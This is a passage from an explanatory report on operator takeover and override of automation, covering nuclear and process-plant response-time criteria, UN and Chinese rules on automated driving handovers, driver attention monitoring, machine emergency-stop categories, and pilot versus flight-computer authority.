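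The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document time limits on manual actions. Tracking matters because plants change after approval. The NRC may review human factors again if a modification replaces automatic actions with manual ones or changes the timing or workload of actions the safety analysis relies on.

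The NRC also considered requiring a time criterion of its own to determine which actions crews could do by hand and which plants had to automate. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff estimated that new requirements would cost about $72 million, but considered the uncertainties very large. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and risk examinations at each plant had addressed the concern.

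Analysts can often calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated a pressurised water reactor in three kinds of emergency to find the latest an operator could act and still prevent core damage. In each case, operators had more time than they needed.

### The shape of the tail

A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, makes almost the same comparison as Sherry and Bashatah's. It treats the time required and the time available as distributions, and calculates the probability that the time required is longer. NRC guidance from 2022 illustrates this with a crew that needs a median of 20 minutes and has a median of 30. At the 95th percentiles, the crew needs 24 minutes and has 35. The guidance then gives the probability of late completion for several assumptions about how the time available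 varies:

| Time available | Probability of late completion |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

Assuming a fixed time available makes the crew look at least 20 times as reliable as any of the alternatives does, and only that row would pass a 0.1% threshold. The four distributions that vary have nearly the same median and 95th percentile, yet the highest result among them is more than eight times the lowest. They differ mainly in how often they produce an unusually short window, and an analyst may have no data on that.

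The time required has the same problem. The NRC guidance suggests a log standard deviation of 0.28 for control room actions when an analyst has only one estimate, which puts the 95th percentile at about 1.6 times the median. But *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) reports that in some data the 95th percentile reached six times the median, and that times vary most for short actions. "Short" here means less than about 20 minutes, so neither figure necessarily applies to drivers. As an illustration, in the earlier example with a median of 3 seconds and a fixed window of 10 seconds, the probability of late completion is about 1 in 100,000 with the smaller spread and 13% with the larger one.

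Analysts have commonly used single numbers for both the time available to operators and the time required. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. The NRC's software does not accept a single number for the time required. It accepts one for the time available, but the guidance warns that this underestimates how often operators respond too late. Chang nevertheless recommends fixed values for now, because so little is known about how the time available varies. Operators can also change the time available, for example by adjusting the flow of water to a steam generator. As of October 2024, the NRC was still working on guidance for these calculations.

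Many cases do not need this precision. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop where an industry specialist divided operator actions into three cases: the operator clearly has too little time, the operator clearly has more than enough, or the margin is close enough to require full distributions. Other participants quickly adopted the idea. A standard could do the same and reserve expensive testing for the close cases.

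Another specialist warned that asking experts for a typical time first biases them towards it, and recommended starting with the shortest and longest. The specialist also listed differences between simulators and real plants that can affect both times.

### Limited credit in process plants

Engineers in chemical and other process plants are more cautious about relying on the operator. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) describes how they apply IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these plants, together with industry guidance. They may count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, but typically assume that it fails at least one time in ten. To assume a lower failure rate, they must support it with a human reliability analysis.

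The person responding also cannot be the one who caused the problem, which would often rule out a driver alone in a car. The alarm must be clear, the response written down and the operator trained. Evidence must show that operators can reliably finish the response within the process safety time, which runs from the detection of a deviation until the plant becomes unsafe.

The credit affects how reliable the other safeguards must be. Suppose an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years, and the company will tolerate the resulting accident once in 1,000 years. If another operator's response to the alarm fails one time in ten, an accident would still happen once in 100 years, so an automatic shutdown must stop nine out of ten of the remaining cases. Without any credit for the alarm response, it would have to stop 99 out of 100. Sherry and Bashatah's threshold lacks this calculation,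 which starts from a tolerable accident rate.

According to Rajeshkumar M., standards call for operators to have 10 to 15 minutes to respond, and automation is mandatory when the process safety time is 10 seconds. The article says a two-minute response could count if tests show that operators consistently manage it. By this practice, a driver who has 10 seconds to take over would earn no credit. Cars differ from chemical plants, since a driver is already at the controls and may need only to press a pedal. But a road vehicle standard that relies on such a quick response should have strong evidence that drivers can manage it.

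The failure rates below are not strictly comparable, because some are assumptions and others are limits. They do show how demanding 0.1% is:

| Situation | Failures assumed or permitted |
|---|---|
| Response to an alarm in a process plant | 1 in 10 |
| Nuclear crew early in an emergency (NRC, 1982) | 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear crew later in an emergency (NRC, 1982) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sherry and Bashatah's threshold, for lateness only | 1 in 1,000 |
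| Automatic nuclear safety controls (NRC, 1982) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pilot in the earlier airliner example | 1 in 10,000 |

### Fast but wrong

An operator can act within the time available and still do the wrong thing. IDHEAS-ECA therefore calculates a separate probability of cognitive error, such as failing to notice a signal, misunderstanding it or choosing the wrong response, and combines it with the probability of being late:

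probability of failure = 1 − (1 − probability of cognitive error) × (1 − probability of late completion)

*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies this to a worker in a small room where toxic uranium hexafluoride starts to leak. The worker has 60 seconds to notice the white cloud, press a button to open the door and leave. The three analysts each estimated the shortest and longest times the worker might need. They used the extremes, 10 and 52 seconds, to set a normal distribution with a mean of 31 seconds. Under that distribution, the worker takes longer than 60 seconds 0.29% of the time.

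The workers' probability of cognitive error is 19.7%. Most of this comes from the decision whether to leave an unfinished job, because a worker might stay to complete it if leaving could make the facility unsafe. Speed therefore accounts for very little of the total risk of about 20%. These figures are model estimates and no real workers were timed, but the gap between the contributions of cognitive error and speed is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

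Chang points out that the two probabilities are difficult to separate in practice. Simulator times include those of crews that made a mistake, such as starting the wrong procedure, and then corrected it. An analyst who uses these times and then adds a probability of cognitive error may count some mistakes twice. Leaving these times out makes crews look faster than they are.

A test with real people can avoid the problem by counting a trial as a failure whenever the operator does not avert the hazard in time, whatever the reason. A driver fails by braking late, steering into traffic in the next lane or never looking up. The scenario also has to include whatever might lead someone to choose badly. If the people in a trial of the toxic leak had no unfinished job, they would probably all walk straight to the door.

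## How do road vehicle rules specify takeover and driver attention?

Road vehicle rules take three approaches to takeover and driver attention. UN Regulation 157 sets fixed takeover times for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems. Drivers using them must watch the road throughout, and the car must check that they do. In June 2026, UN delegates adopted broader rules on automated driving, which rely mainly on the manufacturer's own case that its system is safe.

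All three come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU, Japan and South Korea require official approval before a vehicle goes on sale, and they recognise each other's approvals under UN regulations (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In Canada and the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

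### Ten seconds in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment two years later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver may watch a film but must be able to take over on request.

The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. To count the driver as available, it needs at least two separate signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control. Without them, it must warn the driver and, after 15 seconds with no response, issue a takeover request.

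Blinking shows that drivers are awake, but not that they are following the traffic. A blink check therefore suits Level 3, where the driver only has to be receptive to a takeover request. But a driver absorbed in a film would pass the check and might still need well over 10 seconds to regain steady control.

After requesting a takeover, the system keeps driving and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car slows.

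If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, the car may treat the driver as available for another 30 seconds, warn for 15 seconds and then request a takeover for 10 seconds. It could therefore travel about 2 kilometres in 55 seconds before it starts to slow. Because the car is still driving itself, the delay matters only if the system reaches its limits during that time.

The 10 seconds are the minimum wait before the car begins braking to a stop, and a hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before any event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit, so the request must come at least about 520 metres ahead.

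If something unexpected happens, the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver less than 10 seconds to respond. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, so safety does not depend only on the driver reacting in time.

An inspector can test much of this with a stopwatch, for example by unfastening the belt and timing the car's response. But these clauses test only the car's part of the handover. None of them limits how often drivers may take over late or badly, so a car could meet them all even if one driver in 20 swerved into the next lane while taking over.

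### Continuous attention in Regulation 171

Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It has been in force since 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). A driver who watches a film while using such a system violates the regulation, even if they could take over quickly.

The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car must prompt them to look back. If that has no effect, the car intensifies the prompt, then alerts the driver to take full control. A driver who still does nothing may be ill or asleep, so the car stops itself.

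At 130 km/h a car covers about 180 metres in 5 seconds. In the earlier cruise control example, a glance that began as the fault occurred could last no more than 1.5 seconds. The regulation's threshold can therefore detect a driver who has stopped watching, but it does little about a short glance at the wrong moment. With a much lower threshold, drivers would get a warning for every look at the radio and may learn to ignore it.

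A separate EU rule sets a shorter limit for looking down, for example at a phone. Since July 2026, all new cars have had to warn a driver who does this for 3.5 seconds while travelling at 50 km/h or more.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes to the rules for driver assistance systems, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body. The changes let a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver confirming it. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. The main safeguard is that the car checks whether the driver is looking ahead.

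ETSC objects that the changes require drivers to watch a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The driver also remains legally responsible for everything the car does. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about something else.

The research on monitoring supports much of this, including the test-track study in which drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. But those drivers had their hands on the wheel, which suggests that a hands-on rule gives less protection than it seems to. No longer requiring drivers to confirm manoeuvres may matter more, because a driver who has to approve an overtaking manoeuvre has at least one reason to check the next lane first.

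ETSC gives no measurements of how drivers behave under the new rules, and such measurements would be hard to get in Europe. It notes that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes with assisted driving, whereas US manufacturers must report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). ETSC wants an EU agency that would investigate such crashes independently.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

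On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185, which have the same technical requirements. They cover Levels 3 to 5, from a motorway system with a driver on standby to a taxi with no driver.

The rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user who can take over on request, and ADSF-2, which does not. The FAA's "alternative" category lacks this distinction.

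According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, an ADSF-1 car must verify that its fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a minimal risk condition. SAE International argued in an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that features of both classes must aim to stop the car in a safe place when they leave the conditions they can handle.

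Under the UN rules, the fallback user must be inside the vehicle. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on NewlyPossible.org, gives the other conditions: the user must be correctly seated, able to take over, and touching the steering control before the handover is complete. SAE's taxonomy also allows a remote fallback user.

Before the car hands control to the user, the user must be "suitably engaged", which depends partly on where they are looking. A draft required the user to look at "a" area relevant to driving. In spring 2026 the drafting group changed this to "the" area, as proposed by Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and ETSC. According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of the proposal, the accompanying guidance divides that area into seven zones: the windscreen, two side windows, three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough, depending on the feature and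 the situation.

The definition is more demanding than the blink test in Regulation 157 because it concerns the user's readiness at the moment of handover. But it is still based on posture and gaze, so a driver with a hand on the wheel and eyes on the windscreen might count as suitably engaged without knowing about the car alongside.

### A safety case instead of a stopwatch

The 2026 rules rely more on a safety case than on fixed limits. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts depended on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments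 introduced in the draft* (2026).

According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

Takeover times vary so much that 10 seconds might be generous for one system and too short for another. A rule that covers both lorries on motorways and cars in cities could therefore hardly set a single limit. A safety case can instead set out and justify a time budget for each situation.

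The drawback is that two manufacturers could choose different times for similar situations and both obtain approval. Approval then depends on how well the reviewer can judge evidence that the manufacturer selected. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, anyone can check with a stopwatch whether a car waited 10 seconds.

A safety case for an ADSF-1 feature needs evidence about the people who use it. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that test users should reflect the behaviour, skills and characteristics of the system's likely users, and should not all be engineers. It also encouraged manufacturers to explain their number of participants with calculations. But the Commission removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods when it revised the guidance on how much testing of the fallback response is "sufficient".

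This guidance would give a manufacturer some encouragement to explain its sample size, but it sets no minimum. A reviewer could accept a test with 60 people if the rest of the argument seemed sound, even though showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 people.

The guidance is not binding. The working party adopted a version in September 2026, and the World Forum received a further revision in November. Final adoption depends on another review in January 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on NewlyPossible.org that also covers the UN rules.

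In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align the two parts, simplify the assessment part or remove it. Until the mismatch is resolved, a manufacturer and an approval authority may disagree about what evidence a clause requires.

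Monitoring vehicles after approval could provide evidence that tests cannot. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. If 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a month, there would be 1.2 million requests a year. A failure rate of 0.1% would then produce 1,200 failed handovers, far more than any experiment could observe.

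Such a count would require manufacturers to log failed handovers consistently. Another UK paper for the October meeting lists a failed transition to the fallback user among the reasons a car may enter a mitigated risk condition, and raises questions about how to report and record these events. The evidence would also be available only after the cars were on public roads.

### When the 2026 rules take effect

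Regulation 185 is not yet in force and should take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the working party's secretary had told AFP to expect January 2027.

The treaty notice for Regulation 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation then takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement, or at least 13, have objected. Rejection seems unlikely because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and supported the rules unanimously.

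GTR 26 works differently because it belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, Canada and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a vote of the World Forum formally establishes such a regulation, and each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. Sandhu and colleagues expected GTR 26 to take effect about a month after formal notification, which may be where the one-month figure came from. Even after it takes effect, it places no duty on a manufacturer until a country writes it into national law.

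That may take a while in the US, or may never happen. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until the end of July 2027. The update may cover the design of the interface between car and user. Canada has signalled that it will use GTR 26 in its own rules.

### Proposals for a failed handover

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have already proposed changes to how the new rules treat a handover. They submitted these proposals for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting in Sydney, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises each one.

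The adopted text does not clearly define when a handover begins if the car initiates it. One proposal would make this clearer by specifying that a notice telling the user to prepare does not count as the start. A car could then announce a motorway exit well ahead, let the user finish a sentence in an email, and begin the formal handover later. This resembles the two-stage warnings that researchers have tested.

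The sponsors would require more than one kind of signal, such as sound and light, throughout a handover. This makes sense because drivers respond slowly to purely visual requests. The signals would also have to escalate if the user was not re-engaging as expected.

Under the new proposal, the car would also have to suspend the driver's other activities when a handover starts, but only those that the car provides or enables and that it permits because automated driving is on. A film on the dashboard would stop, but music and navigation could continue. Regulation 157 has a similar clause for the car's built-in screens.

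A handheld phone would presumably keep playing, because the car does not provide it. This is more harmful, because a handheld device delays takeover far more than a fixed screen does. A rule that stops films on the dashboard screen may also encourage people to watch on their phones, where the film won't be interrupted.

If the user is still not suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the car would have to end the attempt and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the car could resume driving itself instead. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended, and why. Otherwise the user might assume that they were driving when the car was, or the reverse.

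If there is too little time for a handover, the car would have to go straight to its own fallback. This follows the principle that an operator should not count as a safeguard against a hazard they cannot deal with in time. The car would need an estimate of how long a handover takes, which the manufacturer would still have to justify.

The sponsors would also change the definition of "suitably engaged". Instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel, they would accept a user who is physically positioned to operate the controls, and they would let the user look at several relevant areas. The user would also have to have responded appropriately to the handover. This last condition is probably the most useful because it tests what the user does, but a standard would have to define "appropriate", since braking hard might be appropriate with a queue ahead but dangerous with a lorry close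 behind.

A further proposal would have the car give up control gradually, which raises questions about overrides as well as takeovers.

In November 2026 seven parties, including the US, China and the EU, asked the World Forum to authorise work on amending the rules. They aim for a first set of drafts by January 2028 and a final set by January 2029. Unless the work goes faster than planned, manufacturers will seek their first approvals under the wording adopted in June 2026.

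### China's mandatory standard

China has turned similar requirements into national law more quickly. It published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

A Level 3 car must monitor whether its user can take over. IGARR's *China* (2026), a research institute's outline of the text from March, lists one annex on this monitoring and another on extra requirements for Level 3 driving on expressways. The system as a whole must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver.

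The standard is more specific than the original Regulation 157 about what happens if nobody takes over. The car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights and must not prevent the user from intervening. Afterwards, the user can't reactivate the system until the car has been restarted. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that a February draft already contained the duty to pull over.

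Stopping at the roadside is safer than stopping in a live motorway lane, where the next driver may not see the stationary car in time. But the car has to cross other lanes to reach the roadside, and its user may be asleep. The manufacturer therefore has to build a system that can change lanes safely by itself, which also makes the car less dependent on its user in other situations.

China also requires outside testing. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. This process combines a safety case with prescribed tests. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined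 driver assistance systems* (2026).

The main differences are these:

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | China's GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | 3 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 and 4 |
| What the person must do | Be able to take over | Watch the road | Be able to take over (ADSF-1 only) | Be able to take over (Level 3 only) |
| What the car checks | Seat, belt and signs of being awake | Engagement with the driving | Readiness, including gaze, before handover | Ability to take over |
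| If nobody responds | Stops, usually after at least 10 seconds | Escalates warnings, then stops | Reaches a mitigated risk condition | Stops, at the roadside if it can |
| Takes effect | 2021 | 2024 | About 30 January 2027 (Regulation 185) | 1 July 2027 for new types |

### Does attention monitoring work?

Attention monitoring changes what drivers do, but there is little evidence so far that it prevents crashes. All these rules depend on monitoring to some degree, and Regulation 171 depends on it most.

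Independent ratings show that many systems on sale have had weak monitoring. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems. It looked at whether each system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, and at how the system escalated its warnings. It rated eleven systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

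Euro NCAP, which rates car safety for European buyers, compares how much an assistance system does with how well it keeps the driver engaged. In 2020 it scored the Tesla Model 3 at 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement. The overall grade counts only the lower of the two scores, so a manufacturer gains nothing by adding assistance that its driver monitoring cannot match. A regulator could apply the same principle by allowing hands-off driving only in cars with better monitoring.

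These ratings assess a system's design and do not measure how attentive its drivers are, which may differ from what the rating suggests. In a study that IIHS published in September 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a little over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot assistance on and received 3,858 attention warnings. For about half of these warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the car to detect it.

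The drivers learned how the warnings worked and responded to the first reminder, so fewer warnings escalated, but they did other things between reminders. Escalating warnings can therefore be very effective at getting drivers to put a hand back on the wheel without improving how well they supervise. The study had only 14 drivers, and nudging the wheel would be less likely to work with an eye-tracking camera. But drivers could learn to look up every few seconds in the same way.

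In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data examined partly automated Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Crash and insurance records rarely show whether the automation was on, so an effect in either direction is hard to detect. They also compared cars with and without automation, so the results can't isolate the effect of driver monitoring.

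The most detailed official investigation concerned Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls on driver engagement were too weak for how much the system allowed drivers to do.

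This differs from Sherry and Bashatah's small sample, in which they judged most rear-end crashes to be beyond the driver's control. NHTSA examined crashes where Autopilot was thought to be in use, and many of the drivers had time to react but did not use it. The 211 crashes do not show how often drivers fail to avoid hazards, because the investigation did not count the hazards that drivers noticed and avoided.

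In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the US, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings, extra checks when the driver switched the system on, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

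## What should an override do, and when should the machine keep control?

An override should stop any harmful action by the automation and leave the machine in a state the operator can manage. The machine should keep control when nobody is ready to take over, and in the few cases where it can reliably prevent a crash that the operator is about to cause. These aims can conflict because the same steering input may come from a driver swerving to avoid a child or from one who has slumped against the wheel.

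### What "the operator can override" leaves open

A rule that the operator can override the automation covers several separate requirements, and a design can meet some of them and fail others.

The operator must be able to find and reach the control. People stop factory machines with a large button, a rope, a bar or sometimes a pedal. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the international standard on emergency stops, adds that the control should be red on a yellow background where practicable.

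The control also has to work when the automation is faulty. If a stop button only sends a request to the faulty software, it may do nothing when the operator most needs it. Mavridou and colleagues treat override authority as a fixed property of the design, and an operator's authority to stop a robot should not depend on the robot's software granting it.

A control that is easy to reach can also be easy to operate by accident. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a worker who accidentally tripped a robot's power switch while a colleague was servicing it, causing the arm to strike the colleague's hand. The switch may have been in the wrong place or moved too easily. An accidental emergency stop on a factory line usually only interrupts production, so designers can put the button within easy reach. An accidental steering input on a motorway is more dangerous. UN Regulation 157 therefore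 lets a driver's steering override the system only above a threshold of force and duration, so that a knee brushing the wheel does not trigger an override.

After an override, the operator needs to know what the automation is still doing. If a nudge on the wheel switches off a car's automatic steering but leaves its speed control running, a driver who doesn't notice the change may let the car drift out of its lane at a steady 120 km/h.

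An override must also leave the system in a safe state. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches stopped the faulty software but disconnected the electric trim that pilots needed to undo its effects. Pressing the override once on a machine that is working properly tests very little of this.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine safety standards define stopping more precisely than most rules on automation do. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European edition of IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The robot examples below come from the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms. The car column is only an analogy.

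| Category | What happens | In a robot arm | Rough equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Motor and power steering cut out at speed |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then power goes off | The arm stays on its path until it stops | The car brakes in its lane, stops and switches off |
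| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and power stays on | The arm stops with its motors still powered | The car stops, ready to move again |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the manufacturer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. As an exception, *EN 60204-1* allows the machine to stay powered after it stops if removing the power would create new risks. The machine must then monitor whether it has stopped and remove the power safely if it has not.

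The emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode. It stays in effect until somebody resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered, and the reset must not restart the machine. If it did, a worker who reset the button after freeing a jammed part could lose a finger when the machine started moving.

ISO 13850 sets the rules for emergency stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) is an earlier edition, which BSI's *BS EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015) has since replaced in Britain. The 2006 edition requires a design in which the person pressing the button does not have to consider the consequences. The designer must work them out beforehand and decide how fast the machine should slow and which equipment must keep running. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a workpiece by magnetism, so cutting its power too early could release the part while it is still moving.

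ISO also excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and forbids using the stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

These principles rule out a simple power switch as the override for a moving car. Suppose the switch cuts the motor at 120 km/h and the car then decelerates at an average of 0.5 metres per second squared, an invented but plausible figure. The car would roll for 1.1 kilometres and take over a minute to stop, perhaps with heavy steering and no way to leave a live lane. Controlled braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop it in about 140 metres and 8 seconds.

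An airliner in flight cannot safely stop. Cutting power to its flight controls would be worse than almost any autopilot fault, so its pilots have a button that disconnects the autopilot and leaves them flying the plane. An override in a factory can end with the machine standing still, but a plane must still be flown after an override, so it matters much more whether the pilots or the automation have final authority.

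### Should a pilot be able to overpower the computer?

Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can safely sustain. *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) describes a typical design. The software caps how fast the pilot can make the aircraft rotate, then fades out the pilot's command as the aircraft nears its limits. It holds the angle of attack below the lower of two ceilings, one of which it calculates from the load the aircraft can bear.

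Aircraft designers disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits set by the flight computers. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, the computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, as well as loads above 2.5 g and banks steeper than 67 degrees. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

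The case for firm limits is that they let a frightened pilot ask for the most the aircraft can give without having to judge where the danger begins. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines over New York in January 2009, such limits helped the captain fly very slowly onto the Hudson River without stalling. A month later, a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo slowed towards a stall. Its stick pusher, which forces the control column forward to lower the nose, activated, but the captain pulled back hard enough to overpower it. The plane crashed, and 50 people died.

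Supporters of pilot authority point out that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that limits depend on sensors. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive of about 30,000 feet at roughly 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed. Firm limits might have made that recovery impossible, although they might also have prevented the roll that led to the dive. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings, and the flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

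These accidents don't show which philosophy is safer overall, because accident reports record false activations but not the stalls that the software prevents. The Hudson landing also supports both sides, because in the last seconds the software weakened the captain's attempt to raise the nose for a softer touchdown.

The Colgan and Qantas cases suggest two conditions that standards writers should consider. A firm limit is easier to justify if there is hardly ever a good reason to exceed it and if one bad sensor cannot trigger it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular limit and aircraft, so a general rule that the pilot, or the computer, always has final authority would be too crude.

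### A system that pulls up for the pilot

The clearest success for machine authority is a system that takes over for a few seconds to keep a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from hard manoeuvring. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to such crashes.

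The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It compares the ground ahead with the aircraft's projected path and starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

Engineers began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots became disoriented and died in separate crashes that November and December. Within four months of its introduction, the system had saved two other pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated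 its count.

One survivor, a trainee from an allied country, lost consciousness under high acceleration, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft clear (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). No alert or takeover request could have helped, because nobody on board could fly the aircraft at that moment.

The system's developer and operator counted the saves themselves, but the saves are fairly convincing because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground has few other ways to survive. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If that estimate and the 75% figure are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. However, a count of saves does not include any harm from false activations.

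Auto GCAS avoids most of the dispute about authority by acting very late. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US Air Force fighters, lists a design rule that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. A fighter pilot may have good reason to fly very low but almost never has reason to fly into the ground. By the time the system acts, a pilot who was able to pull up would almost certainly have done so.

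### Air France 447: a handover at the worst moment

Auto GCAS takes control when the pilot can't fly, but on Air France flight 447 the automation gave up control when the two pilots were least prepared to take over. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

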